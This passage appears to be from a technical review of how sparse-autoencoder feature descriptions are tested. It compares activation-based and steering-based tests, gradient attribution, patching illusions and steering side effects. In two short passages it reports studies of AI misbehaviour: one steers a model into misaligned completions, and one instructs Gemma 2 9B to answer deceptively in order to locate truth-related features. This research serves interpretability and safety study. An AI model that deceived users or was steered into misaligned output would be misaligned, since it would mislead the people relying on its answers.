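The best agent on activations, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, compared with 98.92 for reference features chosen by experts. The best agent on steering, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts. The best agents therefore came close to the expert score on activations, reaching about 94% of it, but reached just 54% on steering. The gap between 92.91 and 31.47 means little by itself because the two scales measure different things.

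The experts had some advantages. Some of their features came from public steering presets, so someone had already picked them for their effects. Tan and colleagues also kept the experts' steering strengths fixed, but used five extra prompts to set the strengths for the agents' features and limit broken text. Still, the expert features scored only 57.75 on steering, even though they separated the texts almost perfectly.

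The search for a Portuguese feature is the paper's main example. The features chosen by Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna produced no Portuguese on any of the six instructions that Tan and colleagues show. Tan and colleagues attribute this to activations that correlate with Portuguese without influencing the output, but these features also had problems on the input side. Claude Opus 5's feature had an activation score of only 41.7, and in the agent's own tests it was more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). The other three were inactive on a Portuguese passage about rain and active on an English warranty statement. More careful activation tests would have raised doubts about all four.

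GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85.0. But its activations were so weak that many other features were more active on the same Portuguese text, so anyone who picked the most active feature would have missed it.

Stricter activation tests can lead to choosing a feature with a smaller steering effect. When searching for a property-listings feature, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a candidate because it was also slightly active on other kinds of advertisement, and chose a more selective one. Kimi K3 accepted the broader feature, which had a larger steering effect. But the broader feature also raised the share of degenerate replies from 32.5% to 52.5%, so Kimi K3's choice was not clearly better.

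If activations are an unreliable guide to steering, features can be chosen by their effects instead. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* does this with an output score, which measures whether steering promotes the tokens that vocabulary projection lists for the feature. Without filtering, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's top 20. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Some of this increase follows from the method, because the output score and the token count use the same 20 tokens.

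The benchmark AxBench is a more independent check because a language model rates each steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, giving an overall score from 0 to 2. The two- to threefold improvement that the paper reports from filtering is relative to lower results published earlier with AxBench. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score 1.9-fold at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and only 1.2-fold, from 0.387 to 0.470, at layer 31.

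Filtering also removes every concept whose feature scores badly. The higher average therefore shows that an output test can predict which features will steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature. In AxBench's published results, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, well above any of the SAE features.

### Differences between layers and kinds of feature

Despite their different designs, the studies all found that a feature may not affect outputs as its description suggests, even when the description scores well on activations. They differ widely on how large the problem is, and much of that difference is due to where in the model the features are.

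Arad, Mueller and Belinkov give the clearest picture of how layers differ. They took 100 random SAE features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared the output score with an input score. To compute the input score, they collected 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature and took the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that are among the feature's top 20 tokens from vocabulary projection

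In the first half of the model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Very few individual features scored high on both.

Neither of these scores uses a description, so the finding does not show that hardly any description could pass both kinds of test. A feature gets a high input score only if the tokens that activate it are also the ones its direction points towards. The invented refund feature responds to "refund" and promotes "sorry", so its input score would be zero, although "mentions of refunds" is an accurate description of its inputs. The finding is that features seldom promote the words they respond to. We would expect this of a model that predicts the next word, since the next word is usually different from the current one.

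The exceptions also fit this explanation. One feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, with an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, responds to the word "contact". Steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", which is also among the feature's top 20 tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that often appear next to their top token. They suggest that such features may be less useful for steering even when their output scores are high.

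Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from vocabulary projection did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones. A description of an early-layer feature's inputs may therefore fail an output test partly because nobody can yet describe the feature's effects well.

Output scores also depend on whether a feature is in the residual stream or an MLP layer. For Gemma 2, the best result on the output test was 66.9% in the residual stream and 49.9% in MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, so its features may be harder to steer with. The 2023 experiment on GPT-2 XL is consistent with this, since swapping MLP neurons in the middle and later layers changed the model's answers only when it was done in several consecutive layers at once. A description of one such neuron could correctly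 state what it contributes and still fail an output test because the contribution is too small to notice.

Results from one model may not carry over to another. When residual-stream SAE features were described from activating text, descriptions of Gemma 2's features passed slightly more often on inputs than on outputs, while descriptions of Llama 3.1's passed more than twice as often on outputs as on inputs. The two sets of SAEs also differ in size and in how they determine which features are active, so the models themselves may not explain the difference. For Llama's neurons, far more descriptions passed on inputs than on outputs, the opposite of the result for its SAE features.

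## Why activation data cannot settle what a feature does

Many descriptions that do well on activation tests do badly on output tests. Better explainers and cleaner activation tests might narrow that gap, but only up to a point. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that a model's activations and outputs on ordinary text do not, in general, determine what happens when someone changes a feature. They also show that researchers with access to the model's weights can calculate the effect of a small change with little compute.

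### Two models with the same data

Suppose two models, A and B, each have internal activity consisting of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is twice h₁ on every natural input. Model A outputs h₁, and model B outputs 0.5 × h₂.

| | h₁ | h₂ | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural input | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Another natural input | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The same input with h₂ raised by 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |

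Models A and B give the same output on every natural input, and h₂ correlates perfectly with that output. But raising h₂ by 1 has no effect on A's output and raises B's by 0.5.

Many other models fit the same data. For any value of t, a model that outputs h₁ + t(h₂ − 2h₁) gives the same output as A on every natural input, because h₂ − 2h₁ is always zero there. Raising h₂ by 1 changes this model's output by t, which could be 100 or −100, so the data don't determine whether raising h₂ increases or decreases the output. More natural inputs wouldn't help, because h₂ would be twice h₁ in all of them.

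The effects of changes that keep to the natural pattern are still predictable. For example, raising h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 2 increases the output by 1 in all of these models. This doesn't hold for changes that break the pattern. Steering with one feature often breaks it, because steering raises that feature without raising the others that normally accompany it.

### The general result

Let H be the model's activity on a prompt, written as a list of numbers, and let F(H) be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention replaces H with H + Δ(H). The edit Δ(H) is the same on every prompt in steering, but depends on how active the feature was in ablation.

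Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as the first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each number in H changes. Multiplying it by the edit gives the attribution, which is the effect the edit would have if the output kept changing at those rates. In the example, the gradient is (1, 0) for model A and (0, 0.5) for model B. The edit is (0, 1), so the attribution is 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

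The other ingredient is the set of directions in which natural activity varies:

V = span{x − x′ : x and x′ are natural activations}

In the example, V contains only multiples of (1, 2). According to Proposition 1 in the paper, if the average edit ū is outside V, the natural data are compatible with every possible value of α(Δ), positive or negative.

The proof builds the alternative models directly. Take any direction ζ at right angles to V and any natural activation x₁, and define

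F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on all natural activity, so F_ζ and F give the same outputs there. But it adds ζ to the gradient everywhere, which changes the attribution by ū · ζ. Scaling ζ by a positive or negative factor can therefore give the attribution any value. The actual effect of the edit changes by the same amount, so the result also holds for large edits. This argument extends one from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). That paper showed that people can manipulate common explanations of a classifier's decisions, and proposed limiting explanations to directions in which the data vary.

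The result applies to correlations, differences between group averages, probe coefficients and anything else computed from natural activations and outputs. The first of its two conditions is that functions like F_ζ must count as possible models. If training ruled them out, activation data might be enough to settle what a feature does, but that would be an extra assumption about training.

The other condition is that the edit must leave V. If natural activity varies in every direction, V includes every edit and the proposition imposes no limit. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V. However, they analysed prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. V therefore had at most 10 dimensions, while a single token's activity had between 768 and 4,096, so almost any edit would have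 fallen outside V. The 99.9% figure shows that these prompts could not determine the effects of steering, but a much larger collection might cover more directions.

### Three reasons a probe can be wrong

A common way to turn activation data into a prediction is a linear probe, which fits a straight line relating a feature's activation to the output. Multiplying the line's slope by the average edit gives the probe-implied change, ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that its gap from the attribution always has three parts:

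ρ − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The curvature term arises when the response to the activation is not a straight line. Suppose the invented refund feature always has an activation of 0 or 8, and the model's replies score 0 or 4 for how apologetic they are. The probe's slope is 0.5, so the probe predicts that raising the activation by 1 will add 0.5 to the score. But if the curve is S-shaped, flat near 0 and 8 and steep in between, raising the activation by 1 from either starting point will barely change the score.

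The omitted-variable term arises when something else normally changes with the feature. In model A, a probe on h₂ has a slope of 0.5 only because h₁ rises with h₂ on natural inputs. Raising h₂ alone does nothing. Similarly, the refund feature might be strongest in angry emails, while a separate anger feature makes the model apologise. The omitted variable can also be the same feature on another token. A probe that reads only the last token of a message misses the effect of ablating the feature at an earlier token, such as the word "refund".

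The covariance term arises when the size of the edit varies with how sensitive the model is to it. Suppose half of the prompts are about refunds and half are about the weather, and the refund feature is at 8 in the refund prompts and 0 in the weather prompts. Mean ablation sets it to 4 everywhere, so half of the edits are −4 and half are +4. The average edit is zero, so the probe predicts no change. But suppose each unit of the feature adds 0.1 to the output in refund prompts and nothing in weather prompts. Then the output falls by 0.4 in the refund prompts, which is an average of 0.2 across all prompts. The covariance term is always zero for steering, because the edit doesn't vary.

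### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers, and they measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected many of the features with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much their activations help predict the output.

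They first tested 380 pairs of a feature and a task, chosen for their large probe slopes. They steered each feature by a very small amount, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 pairs and was almost exactly the right size, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the response to a tiny change. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and between 21% and 50% of them had the wrong sign, depending on the model. For features chosen by FDFI, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's slope.

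Ablation is a harder test, because it removes a feature completely. For each prompt, Guo and colleagues set one feature to zero on every token except the first and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction:

| Correct direction | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The probe did worse than a coin toss because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. This probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, which was often the case. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried probes that averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. These rarely predicted zero, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, and were usually several times too large. So the probe's low scores in the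 table are partly due to its reading only one token, but fixing that doesn't remove the gap. (The comparison for the averaged probes was with the attribution and not with measured ablation effects.)

The paper's main illustration uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first of 39 raises this only to 35.3%, while ablating the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 40.3%, even though the first edit is four times as large. The gradient predicted both increases well, giving 0.012 and 0.224 on the paper's standardised scale, compared with measured increases of 0.015 and 0.201.

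Guo and colleagues note that they chose this example after seeing their overall results. They required a case where features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The example illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

A broader comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the average advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. The comparison favored attribution, which selects features for the same kind of effect that was measured.

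### From numerical scores to text descriptions

The paper is about numerical scores for finding features and doesn't test written descriptions. Its result doesn't affect a description that covers only what activates a feature. For example, a good enough activation test can settle whether the refund feature is active on mentions of refunds, because that depends only on its activations.

A correlational score cannot show whether a description is true when read as a claim about effects. In the two-model example, h₂ has the same activations in A and B. An explainer given only those activations therefore has no basis for describing h₂ differently in the two models, and any description would get the same correlational score in both. But the claim that h₂ raises the output is true of B and false of A. Improving the explainer or the correlational scorer would not remove this limitation.

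This doesn't mean that such readings are usually wrong, only that a high correlational score can't guarantee that they are right.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) class a description's success at predicting a feature's activations on new text as evidence of association, which doesn't confirm the feature's causal role. They also argue that if an intervention on a model's activity makes it refuse a request, this shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the model's only mechanism for refusing.

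In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI studied a feature whose top-activating passages GPT-5 summarised as "long-form political argumentation", including emotionally charged commentary. But when they steered with the feature, GPT-5 described the output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Of all the features they tested, this one made a well-behaved model misbehave the most, increasing misalignment by 53%.

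### Gradients as a cheap check on small changes

Proposition 1 assumes that we know the model's behavior only on natural inputs. Researchers who have the model's weights can also calculate how it would respond to activity that natural inputs don't produce. A backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient at a prompt, which covers every direction, including those in which natural activity never varies. In the two-model example, the gradient on a single natural input is enough to tell A from B.

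A backward pass also takes little compute, because it covers all the features at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically used an SAE with 2 million features, and ablating each one separately would take 2 million runs of the model for every completion. Instead, they used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to good and bad completions of the same prompts. They picked the 100 features with the largest difference and steered with each one to check its effect. Steering changed the model's behaviour for more of these features than for the 100 whose activations differed most between a misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

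The gradient shows which features could make a completion more likely if their activations were raised. Multiplying the gradient by how far a feature's activation is from its average estimates how much that feature actually contributed. The gradient is more useful for choosing a feature to steer with, and the product is more useful for explaining a particular output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each matched the direction of a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each, measured with gradients. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked highly only on the probe list and 1%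 for random features.

The difference was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, at 12.2% against 8.5%. They also chose 16 features by combining the probe with the features' activations, without using the model's gradients. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 13% for 16 features that ranked highly on both original lists. Activation data can therefore still be a useful guide to effects.

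To check a written description with gradients, a tester has to turn the description into something measurable, such as the log-probability of "sorry" and similar words for the description "apologies". The gradient then shows whether slightly raising the feature's activation would make those words more likely, but not whether the feature has other, larger effects that the description leaves out.

### What gradients leave open for large changes

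A gradient is the slope at one point, and the slope can differ elsewhere on the curve. In the S-shaped example, the curve is flat at an activation of 8, so the gradient there predicts that removing the refund feature would not change the apology score, but removing it would lower the score from 4 to 0. The probe would predict this drop correctly, because setting the feature to 0 produces a natural input and the probe's line passes through both points. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the same warning about gradients taken where a response has levelled off.

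Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error. For an edit δ, the change in the output is

F(H + δ) − F(H) = ∇F · δ + ½ δᵀ(∇²F)δ + remainder

The gradient estimate is the first term. The second term measures how the slope changes in the direction of the edit. Doubling the edit doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the estimate's relative error grows with the size of the edit.

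Zhang and Wang mostly tested larger parts of models, such as attention heads. For the five parts that mattered most in each task, the gradient estimate's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect, but the gradient estimate ranked it 27th. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an earlier paper, tested connections between parts and also found a weak match between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects, and in the case the paper examined closely, the response flattened as the edit grew.

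The estimates were much better for single SAE features. In one task on GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found a correlation of more than 0.999 between the estimated and true effects of about 2,500 features in each of two layers. This is probably because one feature is usually a small part of the model's activity, so replacing its value changes that activity only slightly.

Steering can be a much bigger edit. Guo and colleagues increased features by multiples of the highest activation each one reached on their test prompts. The table shows how often the attribution was off by more than half, and how often it correctly picked out the feature with the largest effect per unit of steering:

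| Amount added | Off by more than half | Largest effect picked out |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum activation | 4–24% of pairs | 16 of 28 cases |
| Five maximum activations | 65–74% of pairs | 5 of 28 cases |

Picking at random would be right in about 3 of the 28 cases, so at five maximum activations the attribution was not much better than chance.

Some large changes may be hard to predict from gradients. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that a trained model's activity falls into regions where small changes barely affect the output, and that the output changes sharply at the boundaries. A gradient in the middle of such a region would be close to zero and would not show how far away the boundary was. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tries to measure this distance by rotating the activity until the response in later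 layers passes a threshold. It notes that the flat regions are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

Changing several features together causes further errors in gradient estimates. Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features on the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is". Based on the summed gradient estimates, both ablations should have made "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely. The estimates for the two features they checked individually on the same prompt were close to the measured effects.

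Zhang and Wang offer a partial remedy. They compute the second term of the formula, which takes one extra backward pass, and divide its size by that of the first:

unreliability = |½ δᵀ(∇²F)δ| / |∇F · δ|

A value near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. On GPT-2, adding the second term only to the estimates with high values achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every estimate, with 28% of the computation.

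The correction can also fail when the edit is too large. In one task on the small model Pythia 410M, the correction raised the average error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%, but this takes ten backward passes for each part of the model, so it is often simpler to make the change and run the model.

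## Wrong descriptions that output tests let through

Output-causal tests can pass a false description because the feature was changed too strongly or the alternatives were too easy to beat. They can also fail a true description because the feature's effect did not show up under the test conditions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features and changed its behaviour in ways that fitted the features' descriptions, but they wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

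### Steering at the wrong strength

A false description can pass an output test when the steering is so strong that the model writes the same words after any prompt. Paulo and colleagues call such interventions "trivially interpretable". Matching KL divergence across features limits the problem, but two features can have the same KL divergence even if one changes the subject of the text and the other only breaks its grammar.

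Some tests therefore also rate the quality of the text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the AxBench score, which combines the ratings for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a combined score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), directions from a method called HARP had an average concept rating of 0.78 but a combined score of only 0.20, because steering strong enough to bring up niche concepts also started to break the text. SAE features scored above zero for only one of ten concepts, "JSON references".

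As a further precaution, Tan and colleagues showed their judge the steered reply, the unsteered reply and one steered in a random direction, unlabeled and in shuffled order. The judge also rated how well each reply followed the instruction and flagged text that had degenerated into repetition.

These repairs make it harder for a false description to pass, but they can also reject a true one. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE features differ in how much steering they need for the same effect on behaviour. In deep layers, the amount needed exceeded the maximum the study allowed. An accurate description of such a feature would fail because the test stopped at too low a strength. Testers could adjust the strength according to how crowded the SAE's other directions are around a feature, which partly predicts how much steering it needs, but the correlations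 were moderate at best (up to about 0.55 in absolute value).

### Alternatives that are too easy to beat

In the three-way test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use, a description only has to fit the tested feature's texts better than it fits those of two random features. Suppose it fits the tested feature, and also a share q of all other features, and that the judge guesses between texts that fit equally well. Then:

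pass rate = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) + q²/3 = 1 − q + q²/3

A description vague enough to fit one feature in ten passes about 90% of the time. It would fit about 1,600 features in an SAE with 16,000. For the invented refund feature, "politeness" would pass almost as easily as "apologies", because few randomly chosen features make a model polite.

Long descriptions may also have an advantage on the output test. In three of the four feature groups in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main results, the descriptions that scored best on this test each combined three separate descriptions. Combining them gives the judge three chances to find a match, and the test doesn't penalize parts that match nothing.

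The test can also pass a description that reverses the feature's effect. Half of the steered texts come from lowering the feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they did not distinguish between concepts a feature promotes and concepts it suppresses. If a feature suppresses apologies, lowering it might produce them, so the description "apologies" could pass even though raising the feature makes apologies less likely.

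Chance is another acknowledged source of error, since a description unrelated to the feature passes a third of the time. Repeating the test with new random features and requiring three passes out of three would let through only one unrelated description in 27, but it would do much less to filter out vague descriptions. The vague description above would pass all three rounds 74% of the time, while a true description that passes each round 80% of the time would pass all three only 51% of the time.

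Choosing similar features as the alternatives would help more. If the other two sets of texts came from features for thanking and for condolences, the description "politeness" would fit all three sets and pass only a third of the time. But SAEs often contain features with nearly the same effect, and a true description would fail against one of those about half the time.

The token score from Liu and colleagues, which penalizes suppressed tokens, catches reversed descriptions but only some broad ones. In the earlier refund example, "customer-service language" fits all four tokens, including "thanks", so it scores (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, which is exactly the pass mark. "Apologies and greetings" scores 0.83, the same as "apologies", because greetings neither rose nor fell and so don't affect the score.

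### Descriptions tested on their own evidence

A description written from the tokens a feature promotes has an advantage on any test whose texts contain those tokens. Suppose an explainer is shown that the refund feature promotes "sorry", "sadly" and "regret", and writes the description "condolences". The steered texts contain the same words, so a judge would match the description to them rather than to texts about French cooking. This result confirms that the feature promotes those words, which the explainer was already shown, but not that the model is offering condolences.

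The test isn't entirely circular. Gur-Arieh and colleagues collect token changes on random passages and steer on different prompts, so a pass shows that the effect carries over to new text. Vocabulary projection doesn't run the model, so it is a fairly independent prediction of what steering will do. However, the test doesn't check whether the explainer interpreted the words correctly.

The problem is worse when the explainer is given its own score. Liu and colleagues built an agent, DAFI, that revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds, using the output score and the token changes behind it as feedback. Its final descriptions averaged 66.7% on that score, compared with 27.8% for descriptions the token-change method wrote in one attempt. Much of the gain may be real, but some could come from fitting the description to the score. A second language model agreed with most of the pass decisions,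 but it judged the same evidence by the same rules, so its agreement is weak evidence of how the descriptions would do on new evidence.

One repair would be to steer on new prompts and hide from the judge the tokens that the explainer saw. The judge would then have to rely on the rest of the reply, where a phrase like "that was our mistake" would be evidence for "apologies" over "condolences". But correct descriptions would score too low for features whose entire effect is a handful of words, such as the one that promotes British forms like "whilst".

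A true description can also get a low token score when the feature's effect doesn't show up as particular words, a limit of token lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues admit. For example, "makes sentences longer" could be accurate and still score close to zero.

### Effects that need the right context

Some output tests steer the model on neutral prompts such as "I think", where a feature's effect may not appear. The refund feature might make the model apologise only when there is a customer to apologise to. The description "apologies" would then fail the test even though it is true.

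*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives a clear example of an effect that depends on context. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's activations on the token that records this bit so that they represented the opposite value, and left the visible text unchanged.

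The model then applied the next move to the edited state. Its next bit was correct for that state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and swapped the next move, the answer changed to match the new move.

So this edit doesn't promote any fixed set of words. Its effect depends on the next move, and a list of token changes averaged over many moves might show nothing at all. "The hidden bit of the current state" is an accurate description, but it would presumably fail a test on "I think". (The edit used a small group of directions and not a single feature, though in one version of the task a single direction was enough.)

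The fix is to steer the feature in passages that activate it, as Paulo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do, and to compare the output with an unsteered run so that a description doesn't score well just for matching the prompt. This test doesn't show what the feature does in other passages, and strengthening a feature that is already strong in a passage may have little effect.

### Effects that appear only in unnatural states

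A false description can pass because steering puts the model into a state that ordinary text doesn't produce. Shih and colleagues measured how unnatural a successful intervention can be. They used function vectors, directions built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The task was translating English into Spanish for Llama and changing present-tense verbs to the past tense for Qwen.

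They gave each model 64 new prompts in which the example answers were scrambled, and measured how far each intervention moved it back towards the right answer. For reference, they copied the activity on the last token from the intact prompt into the scrambled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows the other interventions as a percentage of that effect:

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
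|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Same vector, reduced to a natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activity copied from the intact prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

Here, a vector has a natural size if it is as large as the difference between the model's activity on the intact and scrambled prompts at that layer. At its usual strength, the function vector was typically 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The description "translation into Spanish" would pass a steering test for the Llama vector, although the vector did almost nothing at a natural size.

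In Qwen, three other directions of the same length, including the function vector for a different task, had larger effects (61% to 67%) than the tested vector. A random direction had an effect of only 17.5%. Comparing a feature with a random direction, as the benchmark by Tan and colleagues does, therefore gives only weak evidence that an effect is specific to that feature. Llama was more selective, with effects between −32% and 9% for the four other directions.

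This experiment covers one task and one layer per model. The researchers chose each layer because steering worked well there, and they changed only the last token of the prompt. The natural-sized edits may have failed because the models spread the task over several tokens or layers, in which case a true description could fail a natural-sized test. The experiment also used function vectors, and the ratio may be much smaller for SAE features. It is still sensible to keep a feature within the range it reaches on ordinary text, but the effects of smaller changes are harder to tell from noise.

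### The dispute over patching illusions

Another precaution is to copy the feature's value from a different input, so that the value is one the model actually produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can still give the model an ability it doesn't normally use.

The paper's simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first number is disconnected, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

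One direction points equally along the first two numbers. For an input of 1, the network's activity is (1, 0, 1). If we copy the value along this direction from an input of 5, the activity becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. A tester would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although the third number normally carries it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to switch the model's answer. Copying the value along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but copying the activity of the whole layer, which includes the direction, increased that preference by 8%. When they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the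 46.7% fell to 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that a direction can have a disconnected part and still be the one the network uses. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. But raising it by 2 while lowering the second number by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the third number's direction has a disconnected part. Without that part, copying from an input of 5 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full change.

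By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the check ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling what remains to full length doesn't separate them either, because both then give an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels are artificial in this network, because rotating the three numbers swaps their roles. The check is more informative in a real MLP layer, where many different directions affect the output.

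Wu and colleagues also disputed the result from GPT-2, because the direction that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They considered this a failure to find any relevant structure. On the same measure, a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about 50% of the preference. Makelov and colleagues argued that the measure is still meaningful because several parts of the model contribute to the answer, and three contributions of that size would reliably change it.

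Both sides expected such directions to be common, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). They disagreed about whether an effect of this kind is an illusion or a real but unused ability. Either way, the patching result doesn't support a description that claims the model normally uses the direction for the position of names.

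Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a model's activity add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of whole = effect of part + effect of the rest

In one example, a direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as copying the model's entire final state did. To a first approximation, the rest of the state must therefore move the answer back by twice the effect of copying the whole state. The direction has a large effect because the test separates it from activity that normally opposes it. When the researchers trained directions to match the effect of the whole state rather than to maximize the effect, most of the excess disappeared.

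SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so SAE features should be less prone to this problem. But a tester who searches thousands of features for the one with the largest effect probably selects for the same kind of excess. Copying the whole state gives a reference that can reveal an inflated effect, though a feature whose effect stays below the reference may still have the wrong description.

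### Effects on the answer format

Multiple-choice tests have another weakness, because steering may favour an answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), using questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built steering directions from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters and steered with the same directions.

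With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's advantage by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the original target letter still gained 3.00, while the answer with the intended meaning lost 0.33. The letter gained more than the meaning under all five reassignments. When the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers, and shuffled the rows, the effect still followed the symbol's place in its series (third letter, third number) rather than its row on the page.

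Gao and colleagues then used gradients to find the few directions that most affect the model's choice between letters. The steering direction's component along these had 15.4% of the full direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters. A description of the full direction as "socially expected behaviour" would have passed the original test mainly because of this component, which affects which letter the model picks.

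On a second set of moral judgements, Social Chemistry 101, steering instead followed the meaning more than the letter. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the letter had the larger effect on average across four models, but the meaning had the larger effect in Qwen. Reassigning the letters is an easy way to check which one steering follows. It doesn't show whether the effect carries over to free text, where Gao and colleagues sometimes reached different conclusions from those of the multiple-choice test.

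### Side effects

A description can also pass an output test while leaving out most of what the feature does. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision or refusal, and had another language model rate every reply on 67 behaviours. They kept the steering below the strength at which text degenerates. They used six kinds of prompt, from coding questions to messages from angry customers, because a behaviour can only change where it could appear.

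On average, steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The side effects are hard to guess from the label. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model more open about its uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough.

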